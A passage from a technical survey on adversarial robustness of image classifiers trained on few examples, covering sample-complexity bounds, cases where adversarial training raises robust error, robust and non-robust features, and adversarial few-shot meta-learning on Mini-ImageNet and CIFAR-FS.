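$$m = \frac{n}{\sigma^2 + n}\,\bar z$$

where z̄ is the sample mean. With few images and much noise, the factor in front pulls the estimate close to zero. For σ = 5 and one image, a typical pixel of m is about 0.2 in size, although a typical pixel of θ is about 1.

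Given only the training images, we expect new images of class +1 to be scattered around m and those of class −1 around −m, with the same spread. Suppose every pixel of m is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract m from every image of class +1 and add it to every image of class −1. Both classes are now scattered around zero in the same way, so any classifier learned from the training images is wrong half the time on average.

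This attack uses one fixed perturbation per class, which the attacker can compute from the training images without knowing the classifier. The same perturbation therefore works against every classifier trained on those images. The bound contains a logarithm because *every* pixel of m must be below ε, and the largest of d random values is roughly √(2 log d) times a typical one.

The result covers adversarial training too, because perturbed copies of the n training images contain no further information about θ.

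### Black-and-white images

The number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse a Bernoulli model, in which every pixel is either −1 or +1. Each class again has a typical image, and the two typical images are exact opposites. Each pixel in an image matches its class's typical image with probability ½ + τ, independently of the other pixels.

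Ordinary classification is about as easy as in the Gaussian model. With 10,000 pixels, one training image is enough for an error of at most 1% if pixels agree with their class about 62% of the time. Linear classifiers also need a similar increase in examples to become robust. When τ is proportional to d^(−1/4), the smallest value at which one image is still enough, and the perturbation budget is of the same order, they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. If the budget exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it learns from.

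Resisting perturbations takes no extra examples if the classifier first replaces every pixel value of zero or more with +1 and every negative value with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change a pixel's sign, so this step restores the original image exactly. A single training image is then enough to keep the robust error at or below 1% for any such budget.

Two datasets that are equally easy for ordinary classification can therefore differ greatly in how many examples robustness requires. The form of the classifier also matters, as the comparison of linear classifiers with and without the rounding step shows. The rounding step builds in the fact that pixels are black or white, and without it the learner needs more examples. This is the theory behind the fixed filters that helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

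### Later bounds

The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues assume equal, independent noise in every pixel, and their lower bound also assumes a random θ. Dan and colleagues allow any θ, noise that is correlated between pixels, and attacks whose size limit uses other measures of distance. They describe the difficulty of a problem by its adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r. This is the distance between the two class averages, in units of noise, after the attacker has moved them as close together as the budget allows. The best possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). With n examples, the best learner's error exceeds this by an amount of order

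$$e^{-r^2/8}\cdot\frac{d}{n}$$

up to small corrections. Ordinary classification follows the same rule with the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. On this account robustness costs more because the attacker brings the classes closer together, and what remains is a harder classification problem of the usual kind. The difference can be minor or enormous. For attacks with a limit on the overall length of the perturbation, Dan and colleagues show that a small enough budget costs only a constant factor, while larger budgets can cost a factor that is polynomial or even exponential in d.

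Two problems can be equally difficult without an attacker but differ greatly under an L∞ budget of 6/√d, where d is the number of pixels. In the first problem, the evidence is spread evenly, with a class average of 6/√d in every pixel. The attacker can cancel all of it, so no classifier does better than always giving the same answer, however much data it has. In the second, one pixel has a class average of 6 and the rest have none, so the attacker can barely reduce the evidence. The first problem shows that low robust accuracy is not always due to a shortage of examples.

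Dan and colleagues also find that, as examples accumulate, the sample-mean classifier approaches the best classifier for unperturbed images, which is generally not the best one under attack. In their simulation with 50 pixels and up to 12,800 examples, its robust error levelled off above the optimum, while their own method kept improving. Their method estimates the noise covariance between pixels and inverts the resulting matrix. The inversion requires more examples than pixels, so their guarantee does not extend to a handful of images.

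Other results drop the Gaussian assumption and apply to families of classifiers. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels on a given sample. The lower it is, the more closely test performance must follow training performance. According to the summary in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* by Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), they showed that the adversarial version of this complexity is never lower than the ordinary one and depends on the number of input dimensions. This fits the Gaussian theory but is weaker evidence, because Rademacher complexity sets an upper limit on the gap between training and test performance, and a higher limit does not prove that the gap is larger.

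Chen and colleagues also summarise a result by Montasser and colleagues (2019). For some families of classifiers, any learning rule that picks a classifier from the family can generalise poorly under attack, including minimising robust training error. A learner that can build a classifier outside the family generalises well.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) links the need for extra examples to the requirement that a classifier withstand every perturbation. It constructs a family of classifiers for which estimating the best achievable performance takes examples at the ordinary rate if the classifier may fail on a share ρ of the perturbations, but more by a factor of log(1/ρ) if it must withstand them all. Because ρ can be arbitrarily small, ignoring a tiny share of perturbations can save any number of examples. The paper shows only that such a family exists, but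 the result agrees with the arithmetic above, where random changes did no harm and the worst change was disastrous.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extends the theory to learners with experience of related problems. It studies a simplified transformer, a type of network that can use labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. Adversarial training on many Gaussian problems, each a rotated copy of the same pair of classes, prepares the network for new rotations. Given n unperturbed examples of a new problem, it approaches the best possible robust error, and the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Even with this training, the network needs more examples for robust classification than for ordinary classification to come equally close to the optimum.

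*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) shows that robust learning need not take much more computing time than ordinary learning when the inputs are Gaussian and the classifier's decision boundary is not too large. This result is about running time, so it does not change the lower bound on the number of examples.

### When more examples widen the gap

Chen and colleagues study how much higher the loss on *unperturbed* test images is for an adversarially trained classifier than for an ordinary one, and whether more data narrows this gap. The gap does not measure robust accuracy. In their Gaussian model, the loss is the negative of the score that the classifier computes for the correct class, and the size of each weight is capped at a fixed value.

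In this model, ordinary training gives every pixel a weight of the maximum size, with the same sign as that pixel's average in the sample. Adversarial training does the same, except that it gives zero weight to any pixel whose average is within ε of zero.

Suppose again that the true class average is 1 in every pixel, the noise is 5 and the budget is 0.5. With one or two examples, the sample averages are so noisy that most of them exceed 0.5 in size. Adversarial training discards the few pixels whose averages don't, and this does little harm because those pixels are misleading almost as often as they are useful. As examples accumulate, the signs of the averages become more reliable, so a larger share of the discarded pixels are useful. Eventually nearly all the averages are close to 1, adversarial training keeps every pixel, and the two classifiers agree.

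The theorem confirms that the gap first widens and then closes. With these numbers, it guarantees that the gap grows with every added example up to at least 37, and a direct calculation puts the peak near 85. If the budget ε exceeds the class average, the sample averages settle below ε and the gap grows at every sample size.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) likewise finds that more data can help or hurt generalisation, and adds a third possibility, double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as the sample grows.

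These results do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because a classifier can become more robust even as the gap between its clean loss and a standard classifier's grows. A gap in loss also does not have to mean a gap in accuracy. At the peak in the example above, both classifiers label nearly every unperturbed image correctly, and only the size of their totals differs.

The rise and fall loosely resembles the reduction in clean accuracy that Raghunathan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not predict the slight advantage they could see with 10 images per class, because adversarial training never improves clean loss in the theorem's model.

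### How far the argument reaches

The bounds describe how the number of examples needed grows with the number of pixels, but they are nearly useless for predicting the number itself. The main theorems leave their constants unspecified, but the appendix to Schmidt and colleagues' paper gives explicit ones for σ up to d^(1/4)/32 and ε up to 1/4. With 10,000 pixels and the largest noise and budget in those ranges, the upper bound is 400 examples. The lower bound at the same noise level is only about one twelve-thousandth of an example. If θ is 1 in every pixel, the exact formula shows that a single example is enough.

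The worked example uses more noise and a larger budget than the explicit upper bound allows. The lower bound still applies, but it rules out only sample sizes below 0.085, so it excludes no actual sample size. The attack in the proof needs every pixel of the estimate m to be below 0.5, and after one training image about 1% of pixels would exceed that. The failures in the table therefore come from direct calculation for two learners, and the theorem does not show that all learners would fail. With a budget of 0.5 and noise levels at which ordinary classification still succeeds, the explicit lower bound rules out robust learning from one example only when images have at least about a million pixel values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

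*Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, reads too much into the bounds when it infers that the gap between robust and ordinary error grows in proportion to √d/log d. This cannot hold for large images, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The theorems compare how many examples each task needs, and that ratio does not translate directly into percentage points of accuracy.

Real photographs of frogs vary in pose, colour and background, and these variations affect many pixels together, whereas the model treats each photograph as one average frog plus independent noise in every pixel. In the model, one example per problem is also enough for ordinary classification, but networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 need far more.

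Robustness also improves much faster with added data in the worked example than on CIFAR-10. In the worked example, robust error falls from nearly 100% to about 1% between one and nine examples. On CIFAR-10, by rough comparison, ten times as many images did not quite double robust accuracy. Xiong and colleagues criticize most theory on data and robustness for relying on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. The Gaussian model is better evidence that small estimation errors accumulate than it is for any particular number of images.

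For training on a few images, the most important assumption is that the learner has no useful prior knowledge of the class averages. The lower bound averages over random values of θ, so it applies to algorithms that must work for most of them. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do better on the values of θ that correspond to real images, while doing worse on others. Convolutional layers already build in some of this knowledge, because they treat neighbouring pixels as related and look for the same patterns everywhere in an image. Unlabelled images, which the bound does not count, can also provide information about θ. A learner that knew θ in advance would need no training images, and in the worked example its robust error would be far below one in a billion.

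## When is adversarial training on few images worse than ordinary training?

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang show in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, for some attacks and small training sets, adversarial training produces a higher robust error than ordinary training does, even under the attack it trains against. The bounds of Schmidt and colleagues show that robust classification needs more images than ordinary classification, but they do not compare the two training methods on the same few images.

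### Attacks that remove information

These attacks, which Clarysse and colleagues call directed attacks, remove information about the true class. Examples are a small black square covering part of the object, a sticker on a stop sign, motion blur on a flying bird and poor lighting. A person can still recognise the object, but the change is visible and leaves even the best classifier with less evidence.

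An attack is directed if, for any reasonably accurate classifier, the most harmful perturbation is close to the one that would most harm the ideal classifier. PGD within 8/255 is not directed, because it can exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

### Clean error and susceptibility

A test image counts as a robust error if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right and an attack can change the answer. Susceptibility is the share of test images whose predicted class an attack can change, whether or not the prediction was right. It follows that

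$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

The two sides can differ because the right-hand side counts an image twice if the classifier gets it wrong and an attack can also change the wrong answer.

A classifier is useful under attack only if its clean error and susceptibility are both small. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" has a susceptibility of zero but a clean error of 90%. Adversarial training lowers susceptibility but usually raises clean error. If clean error rises more than susceptibility falls, robust error can rise.

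### A linear model of the harm

Clarysse and colleagues prove that adversarial training on few images does worse than ordinary training in a simple two-class problem. Each image is a list of d numbers. The first number is r/2 for class +1 and −r/2 for class −1. The other d − 1 numbers are noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the class. The attacker may change only the first number, by up to ε_test, which is less than r/2. A classifier that used only the first number would therefore classify every image correctly, even under attack.

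The learner is not told which number matters. It looks for the maximum-margin classifier, the weights of fixed length that keep the closest training image as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Gradient descent on a standard loss converges to this solution if it runs long enough.

With fewer images than noise dimensions (n < d − 1), some combination of the noise values always separates the two classes in the training set perfectly. Call the margin of the best such combination γ. It is roughly

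$$\gamma \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}$$

so the noise looks more informative the fewer images there are. The maximum-margin classifier uses both sources in proportion to the margin each one offers. It weights the signal and the noise in the ratio r/2 to γ.

Now train against the same kind of attack, with a budget of ε_train. The worst perturbation of a training image always moves its first number towards the boundary by the full budget. Adversarial training therefore gives the same classifier as ordinary training on images that someone has already moved. In those images the signal offers a margin of only r/2 − ε_train, while the noise still offers γ, because the attack doesn't touch it. The new ratio is r/2 − ε_train to γ, so the classifier relies less on the only number that matters. Its robust error is

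$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right)$$

By the theorem, when n < d − 1, robust error rises strictly with the training budget for every test budget below r/2. Clean error rises too, since it is the robust error at ε_test = 0. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the increase, and this bound grows with d/n. A corollary covers an attacker who may change any of the numbers as long as the changes add up to no more than the budget. This attacker does best by applying the whole budget to the number with the largest weight, which is the signal if the signal is strong enough.

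### The size of the effect

Suppose there are 1,000 numbers per image, r = 12 and σ = 1, and the attacker can move the first number by 4.5 of the 6 units that separate it from the boundary. With 50 training images, γ is about 4.5. Ordinary training weights signal and noise in the ratio 6 to 4.5, and adversarial training at the same budget as the attack weights them 1.5 to 4.5. The formula gives these error rates:

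| Training images | Ordinary training, clean error | Ordinary training, robust error | Adversarial training, clean error | Adversarial training, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 26% | 26% | 44% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 2% | 2% | 31% |
| 500 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 6% |

The two middle columns are identical because the training budget and the test budget enter the formula in the same way. Training against the attack reduces performance on clean images as much as the attack reduces an ordinary classifier's performance.

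The figures are approximate because γ varies from sample to sample. For 50 images, the proven bounds on γ imply with 95% probability that robust error is between 0.2% and 6% for ordinary training and between 23% and 35% for adversarial training, so the approximation doesn't change which is worse. For 500 images, the approximation of γ is too high, and a more exact calculation lowers the 6% figure to about 1.5%. Adversarial training does the most harm at intermediate sample sizes. With 5 images the difference narrows because ordinary training also fails to find the signal.

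In this example most of the damage comes from susceptibility. The adversarially trained classifier gets only 2% of clean images wrong, but the noise now nearly cancels the signal so often that the attack can change its prediction on another 29%. When the signal is weaker, the damage comes from clean error instead. With r = 6, 50 images and both budgets at 2.5, adversarial training reduces susceptibility from 37% to 21%, but clean error rises from 2% to 37% and robust error from 37% to 48%. Clarysse and colleagues expect this second pattern to dominate in small samples, and it is the one they find in photographs.

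The model explains why adversarial training can do harm, but not why it does better than ordinary training when there are enough photographs. In the model, adversarial training never does better. Once there are more than about twice as many images as noise dimensions, no combination of noise values is likely to separate the training images, so both methods find the true signal and make no errors.

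### Masks on CIFAR-10

In the first set of experiments, the attacker could black out any 2 × 2 square of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, which is 4 of its 1,024 pixels. Clarysse and colleagues tested every position of the square on every test image. That would have been too slow during training, so they used the gradient to pick a few promising positions and trained on the worst of them.

With small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training led to a higher robust error than ordinary training, and with large subsets to a lower one. The 2022 version of the paper gives detailed results for four networks trained on 500 images, or 50 per class. Each cell shows the result of ordinary training first and that of adversarial training second:

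| Network | Clean error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

Adversarial training did not increase the difference between robust and clean error, which is the share of images that a network classifies correctly until they are attacked. This share fell from 20% to 14% for ResNet34 and stayed at 15% for VGG11, with the other two networks in between. The whole increase in robust error therefore comes from images that the networks now get wrong without any attack. In robust overfitting on the full dataset, by contrast, clean error hardly changes.

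The differences in robust error are 2 to 8 points, small enough for the training settings to matter. Clarysse and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights for low robust error. For ordinary training, they report settings that vary by network, with a penalty at least 100 times as strong as in adversarial training. For adversarial training, they report the same settings for all four networks. More tuning might narrow the differences, although clean error rises by 8 or 9 points in all four networks.

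With 500 images, checking more candidate positions for the worst mask during training reduced susceptibility but raised clean error by more, so robust error went up. The linear model predicts this, since a better search covers the informative part of the picture more reliably. So the usual advice to train against the strongest attack available seems wrong for directed attacks and small samples.

### Lighting and blur on Waterbirds

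In the Waterbirds experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The lighting attack brightens or darkens the bird by up to 0.3 of the brightness range and leaves the background unchanged. The blur attack adds motion blur to the bird. At test time, Clarysse and colleagues tried 65 levels of lighting, or all 15 levels of blur, to find the most harmful one.

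Under the lighting attack, adversarial training was worse than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 images and better with more. With 20 images, robust error rose steadily with the training budget. Susceptibility fell slightly, but clean error rose much more. Under the blur attack, adversarial training hurt slightly with 20 images and helped with 50. The number of images needed for adversarial training to help therefore depends heavily on the attack, even on the same dataset.

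Early stopping, the best remedy for robust overfitting, reduced the harm but did not remove it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, when each was stopped at its best point on held-out images. Both methods probably benefit from held-out images that someone with only 20 labelled images could hardly spare.

An experiment with hand gestures comes closest to the linear model. A linear classifier learned to distinguish a pointing index finger from an "L" sign in 300 infrared images of 40,000 pixels each, and the attack covered part of each image with a black square. Robust error rose with the size of the square used in training. The classifier has one weight per pixel, and after adversarial training more of the weight lay on the background, as the theory predicts.

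The ICLR 2023 version of *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* leads with Waterbirds and moves CIFAR-10 to an appendix. On Waterbirds, ordinary training has a clean error below 10% even with the smallest training set, and adversarial training still does harm. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to doubt, because with 500 training images even ordinary training gets 40% or more of clean test images wrong, so both methods may have learned little. The 2023 version also finds the same crossover under the lighting attack with two more networks, VGG19 and DenseNet121.

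It also gives a lower bound for the linear model, where robust error is at least clean error plus half the susceptibility. Reducing susceptibility therefore cannot lower robust error by much if clean error rises by the same amount.

The result does not seem to have been independently replicated. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) cites it, but its own experiments use large samples and compare adversarial training with certified training, which trains the network to withstand an overestimate of what any perturbation could do to it.

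### Ordinary pixel-bounded attacks

Adversarial training did not cause this harm under ordinary pixel-bounded attacks. The 2023 version repeats the Waterbirds experiments with limits on the change to each pixel and on the length of the perturbation, and measures robustness with AutoAttack. With as few as 20 images, adversarial training against perturbations of limited length raised clean error but lowered susceptibility by more, so robust error fell. Under a pixel limit of just 2/255, ordinary training had a robust error of 100%, and adversarial training did somewhat better.

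Adversarial training could not have done worse in the second comparison, because the ordinary network's robust error was already 100%. The test with limited length is more informative because Clarysse and colleagues chose the budget so that the ordinary network kept some robust accuracy, and adversarial training still did better. For the attacks that most studies of adversarial training consider, a small sample therefore seems to reduce the method's benefit without making it worse than ordinary training.

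Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by about as much in the mask experiments as on the full CIFAR-10, but there is less robustness to gain. On the full CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Raghunathan and colleagues quote a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 3.5% for ordinary training, against 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy is 8 points lower with adversarial training, but the attack lowers accuracy by only about 42 points instead of nearly 92. In the mask experiments, clean accuracy also fell by 8 or 9 points, but the attack lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy by only 15 to 20 points, and adversarial training reduced that loss by at most 6 points. The networks and sample sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that adversarial training is most likely to do harm when an ordinary classifier already withstands most of the attack.

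*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) is consistent with this interpretation. It proves that in a model with structured data, ordinary training produces a classifier that is almost perfect on clean images but fails on nearly every image under attack. In that setting, adversarial training can hardly do worse than ordinary training on attacked images.

### When only clean accuracy suffers

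In the toy problem of Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training turns a straight line into a staircase, which raises the error only on clean inputs. Under attack, the adversarially trained predictor has a lower error than the ordinary one at every sample size. As in the model above, the ideal predictor is both accurate and robust, so the harm comes from the small sample and not from a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

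In the staircase problem, training on perturbed inputs corrects the predictor, at least near the inputs in the sample. In the linear model, the perturbations shrink the signal, so training on them makes the classifier rely on other features.

Two further results limit what the staircase can explain. In small samples, training on randomly chosen perturbations had a similar effect on clean accuracy, so the damage does not require worst-case ones. When the correct output is the same everywhere, adversarial training helps by averaging out random errors in the training outputs, and makes no difference if there are none. This averaging may be why adversarial training can resemble ordinary data augmentation in small samples, although nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in photographs.

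### Images with too little signal

In the linear model, every image has the same signal, and the attack cannot erase it. Real training sets contain images in which the object is small, dark or partly hidden, and an attack that is harmless on most images may remove everything useful from these.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a model in which some training images are hard, meaning that their signal is smaller than the perturbation budget. In this model, adding hard images to the training set lowers robust accuracy both on hard test images and on test images with a stronger signal, although it raises clean accuracy on the hard ones.

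*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves a more extreme result for a small network. If a small share of the training images has class features that the network cannot learn, the network eventually memorises the noise in at least one of those images during adversarial training. Robust error then approaches zero on the training images but is close to one half or higher on test images, no better than guessing between two classes. Here too, the network learns noise in place of the signal, but the theorem does not compare adversarial with ordinary training, so it does not show that ordinary training would have done better.

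Neither theorem depends on the sample being small. The problem they describe could be worse with few images, since one hard image out of ten is a larger share of the training set than one out of thousands. But a small sample may also contain no hard images.

### Robust and non-robust features

A common way to describe what adversarial training gives up comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

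$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training penalises the use of non-robust features.

Two experiments with CIFAR-10 support the idea that such features exist in photographs:

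1. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and built a new picture for each training image. They started from an unrelated image and altered it until the network's second-to-last layer, which feeds its final linear classifier, responded much as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robust accuracy on the original test set. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the result had almost no robustness.
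2. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures in the new training set all seemed to have the wrong label. A network trained on them still classified unaltered test images well, so the small perturbations must carry information about the classes that holds for new images.

This offers a reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, since the training prevents the network from using part of the evidence. It does not by itself explain why the drop in accuracy should grow as images become fewer, because the definitions average over all images the classifier might meet and do not include sample size. Explaining the trend on CIFAR-10 subsets requires the separate, plausible claim that the remaining robust features take more images to learn.

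Clarysse and colleagues describe directed attacks in the same terms. They say that the attack makes every robust feature less useful while adversarial training relies more on robust features, and that with few images it puts weight on robust features that may be useless. Their linear model shows that these terms fit only loosely. With r = 12 and a budget of 4.5, the signal has a usefulness of 1 on clean images and 0.25 under attack, so it is robust by the definition. The noise has a usefulness of zero. It seems useful only because it separates the 50 training images by chance, and it seems robust because the attack doesn't change it. Adversarial training therefore puts less weight on the signal, which is useful and robust, and more on the noise, which is useful only in the training sample.

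The theory of non-robust features is also disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that the theory leaves out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for other sources of vulnerability.

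Bugs of this kind may matter more when images are few. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the attacker exploits errors in the estimated weights, and a perturbation that follows those errors carries no information about the true class. The errors are largest in small samples. Both experiments of Ilyas and colleagues start from networks trained on full datasets, where such errors should be smaller. The relabelling experiment could be repeated with perturbations computed against a network trained on 50 images per class. If a new network no longer learned anything useful from the relabelled images, that would suggest that the perturbations exploit estimation errors rather than non-robust features.

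## Does knowledge from other data help when a class has only a few images?

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to learners with no useful prior knowledge of the classes. Someone with five photographs of a rare bird can usually get thousands of photographs of other things, and a network can learn from those first. Adversarial training on those other photographs gives the network some robustness on the rare bird too, though its robust accuracy stays low. Researchers disagree about which form of training works best.

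### The few-shot test

In the standard test, a network trained on the base classes receives K labelled images of each of five novel classes, then classifies other images of those classes, with and without perturbations. The attacker perturbs only the images to be classified. Researchers average the results over a thousand or more such tasks.

Most results come from Mini-ImageNet and from CIFAR-FS, which splits the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 the same way. The figures below are for five-class tasks and, in most cases, a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

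A classifier that gives every image the same label has 20% robust accuracy on a five-class task, so robust accuracy near 20% is not evidence of robustness, even when clean accuracy is much higher.

### One training episode

Many methods for this problem use meta-learning on small tasks, called episodes, built from the base classes. In 5-way 1-shot training, an episode goes like this:

1. Draw five of the 64 base classes at random.
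2. Take one labelled image of each class as the support set, and some other images of the same five classes as the query set.
3. Adapt the network to the support set.
4. Classify the query images with the adapted network and compute the loss.
5. Go back to the weights from before the adaptation, and adjust them so that the same adaptation would have led to a lower loss.

The last step favours weights that adapt well to a new task, whatever its classes. At test time, the K labelled images of the novel classes are the support set.

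Methods differ mainly in how they adapt. MAML adjusts every weight with a few gradient steps. ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet fit only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. ProtoNet averages the features of each class's support images and assigns a query image to the class with the nearest average. R2-D2 fits a ridge regression, and MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin.

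Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, found that ordinary meta-learning provides no robustness. With five images per class, ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet had clean accuracies of 70% to 84% on the two datasets. The attack reduced all three to 0.00%, both in this setting and with one image per class.

They also tried adversarial training on the few images of the novel classes. They took a MAML network trained normally on the base classes and adapted it to the novel classes using PGD-perturbed images. With five images per class on Mini-ImageNet, this raised robust accuracy from 0.03% to 1.55% and lowered clean accuracy from 60% to 32%. With one image per class, robust accuracy rose only to 0.20%. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the network withstood most attacks even without this step, much as networks do on MNIST.

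### Adversarial querying

The method that Goldblum and colleagues propose, adversarial querying, changes only the fourth step of the episode. After the network has adapted to the support images, a PGD attack perturbs the query images to raise the adapted network's loss. The support images stay clean. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\right]$$

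where A(θ, S) stands for the weights after adapting θ to the support set S, and F is the network with those weights. The query loss stands in for the loss on new images after adaptation. A low loss on perturbed query images should therefore mean high robust accuracy on new tasks.

Goldblum and colleagues compared this with a simpler approach, robust transfer. They trained the same feature extractor on all the base classes at once with ordinary adversarial training, then fitted the same kind of classifier to the clean images of the novel classes.

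| Task | Classifier | Transfer, clean | Transfer, robust | Adversarial querying, clean | Adversarial querying, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | ProtoNet | 25.6% | 18.1% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | R2-D2 | 27.9% | 17.7% | 37.9% | 20.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | ProtoNet | 31.1% | 22.3% | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | R2-D2 | 39.1% | 25.3% | 57.9% | 31.5% |
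| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | ProtoNet | 35.2% | 26.3% | 42.3% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | R2-D2 | 38.2% | 26.8% | 52.4% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | ProtoNet | 46.0% | 35.6% | 63.5% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | R2-D2 | 53.3% | 33.3% | 69.3% | 44.8% |

With one image per class on Mini-ImageNet, neither approach does noticeably better under attack than a classifier that always gives the same answer. With five images, adversarial querying has higher robust accuracy in every comparison, by about 4 to 11 points. With one image and ProtoNet, the two approaches have nearly the same robust accuracy.

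The two approaches differ even more in clean accuracy, by up to 21 points. A network that recognises so few unperturbed images cannot score well under attack, so the transferred networks may have done worse because they were poor classifiers in general. Goldblum and colleagues did not tune the training settings for any method, and later versions of robust transfer have much higher clean accuracy.

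### What to perturb

Other methods perturb different parts of the episode. ADML, an earlier variant of MAML, adapts to clean support images and tests on perturbed query images, and also adapts to perturbed support images and tests on clean query images. R-MAML keeps the support images clean and uses each query image in both clean and perturbed form. *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does the same with a different few-shot classifier, and adds a penalty if the network's features or predictions for the two forms differ. *Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (LCAT; Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) alternates between five training passes with clean query images and five with perturbed ones, which halves the number of passes that need an attack.

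Perturbing the support images as well doesn't seem to help. With MAML and five images per class on Mini-ImageNet, Goldblum and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 23.1% when they perturbed only the query images (adversarial querying) and 22.6% when they perturbed both sets. ADML had a lower robust accuracy, 18.5%, but its clean accuracy was 48%, compared with 33% for adversarial querying. The paper that introduced ADML had tested it only against a weak attack.

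*Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Duan, Kang and colleagues, 2022) compared three of these methods with the same network and the same weight on clean and perturbed images. Its attack on Mini-ImageNet was much weaker, with 10 steps and a budget of 2/255. With five images per class and a 12-layer network, robust accuracy was 42.1% for ADML, 45.5% for adversarial querying and 44.8% for R-MAML, and clean accuracies were between 65% and 68%. Plain MAML had 70.2% clean accuracy but only 7.2% robust accuracy. Perturbing the query images in some form therefore matters far more than which of the three methods is used.

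Adversarial querying usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and Duan and colleagues link this drop to less varied features. They counted how many independent directions account for 90% of the variation in the features of clean images. With one support image per class during training, the count was 80 for plain MAML and 22 for the robust version. With seven support images per class, the counts were 179 and 89.

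This suggested using more support images in training than in testing. In 1-shot tests with a small four-layer network, raising the number of support images in training from one to six increased clean accuracy from 37.2% to 43.8%, close to plain MAML's 45.0%. Robust accuracy fell by about a point, to 26.7%. The tests still used only one image of each novel class, so most of the clean accuracy lost relative to plain MAML was due to how the network had learned the base classes, which had plenty of images.

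With five images per class, LCAT appears to beat adversarial querying on both clean and robust accuracy, but the comparison is weak. Using R2-D2, Liu and colleagues report 39.2% clean and 24.8% robust accuracy for LCAT, compared with 35.1% and 23.9% for adversarial querying. Goldblum and colleagues had obtained 57.9% and 31.5% with adversarial querying on the same benchmark, so the version that LCAT beat seems to be undertrained. LCAT's own scores are also lower than Goldblum and colleagues' results.

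The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage of training in episodes depends on the perturbation budget. They compared episodes with ordinary adversarial training followed by transfer, using five images per class on Mini-ImageNet and a single-step FGSM attack:

| Budget (share of the brightness range) | Ordinary adversarial training | Adversarial training in episodes |
|---|---|---|
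| 0 (clean accuracy) | 52.6% | 67.3% |
| 0.003 | 44.6% | 55.2% |
| 0.007 | 35.2% | 41.9% |
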